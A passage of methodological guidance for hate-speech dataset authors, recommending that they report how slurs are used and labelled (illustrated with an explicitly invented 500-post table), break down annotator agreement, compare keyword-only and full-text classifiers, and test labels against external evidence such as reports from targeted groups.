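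The authors should then report how people use the most common slurs in the dataset and which labels those uses received. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how language models moderate reclaimed slurs, has a suitable list of uses, including quotation, counter-speech, discussion of the word, sarcasm and recollection of an earlier incident. For an invented dataset with 500 posts containing one slur, the report might look like this:

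| Use of the slur | Posts | Labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 430 | 421 |
| Quotation or counter-speech | 40 | 22 |
| Reclaimed use | 20 | 13 |
| Discussion of the word | 10 | 4 |
| Total | 500 | 460 |

A rule that flags every post with the slur would match 92% of these labels. Better models would not solve the problem, because the annotators labelled 39 of the 70 other uses hateful. People other than the annotators should classify the uses, because otherwise the same reaction to the word could influence both the classifications and the hate labels.

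Agreement between annotators is more informative when dataset authors report it separately for posts with and without slurs, and for each use of a slur. They should also say who the annotators were and whether any belonged to the groups concerned. About half of the datasets in Wang and colleagues' survey (69) had missing or unclear descriptions of quality checks.

For each label, the authors should compare a classifier given only the listed words with one given the whole text. An overall figure, such as the one for the 50 words in the Davidson data, does not show which labels the words help to predict.

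Tests on another dataset are most convincing when it uses the same definition and has a similar share of hateful posts, but its makers found the posts without the same keywords. Jacobs and Wallach also recommend checking whether a measure predicts related facts not used to construct it. For hate speech, this could be whether members of the targeted group reported the post. If their reports closely matched the labels among posts with the same slur, the labels would have to reflect something besides the slur.
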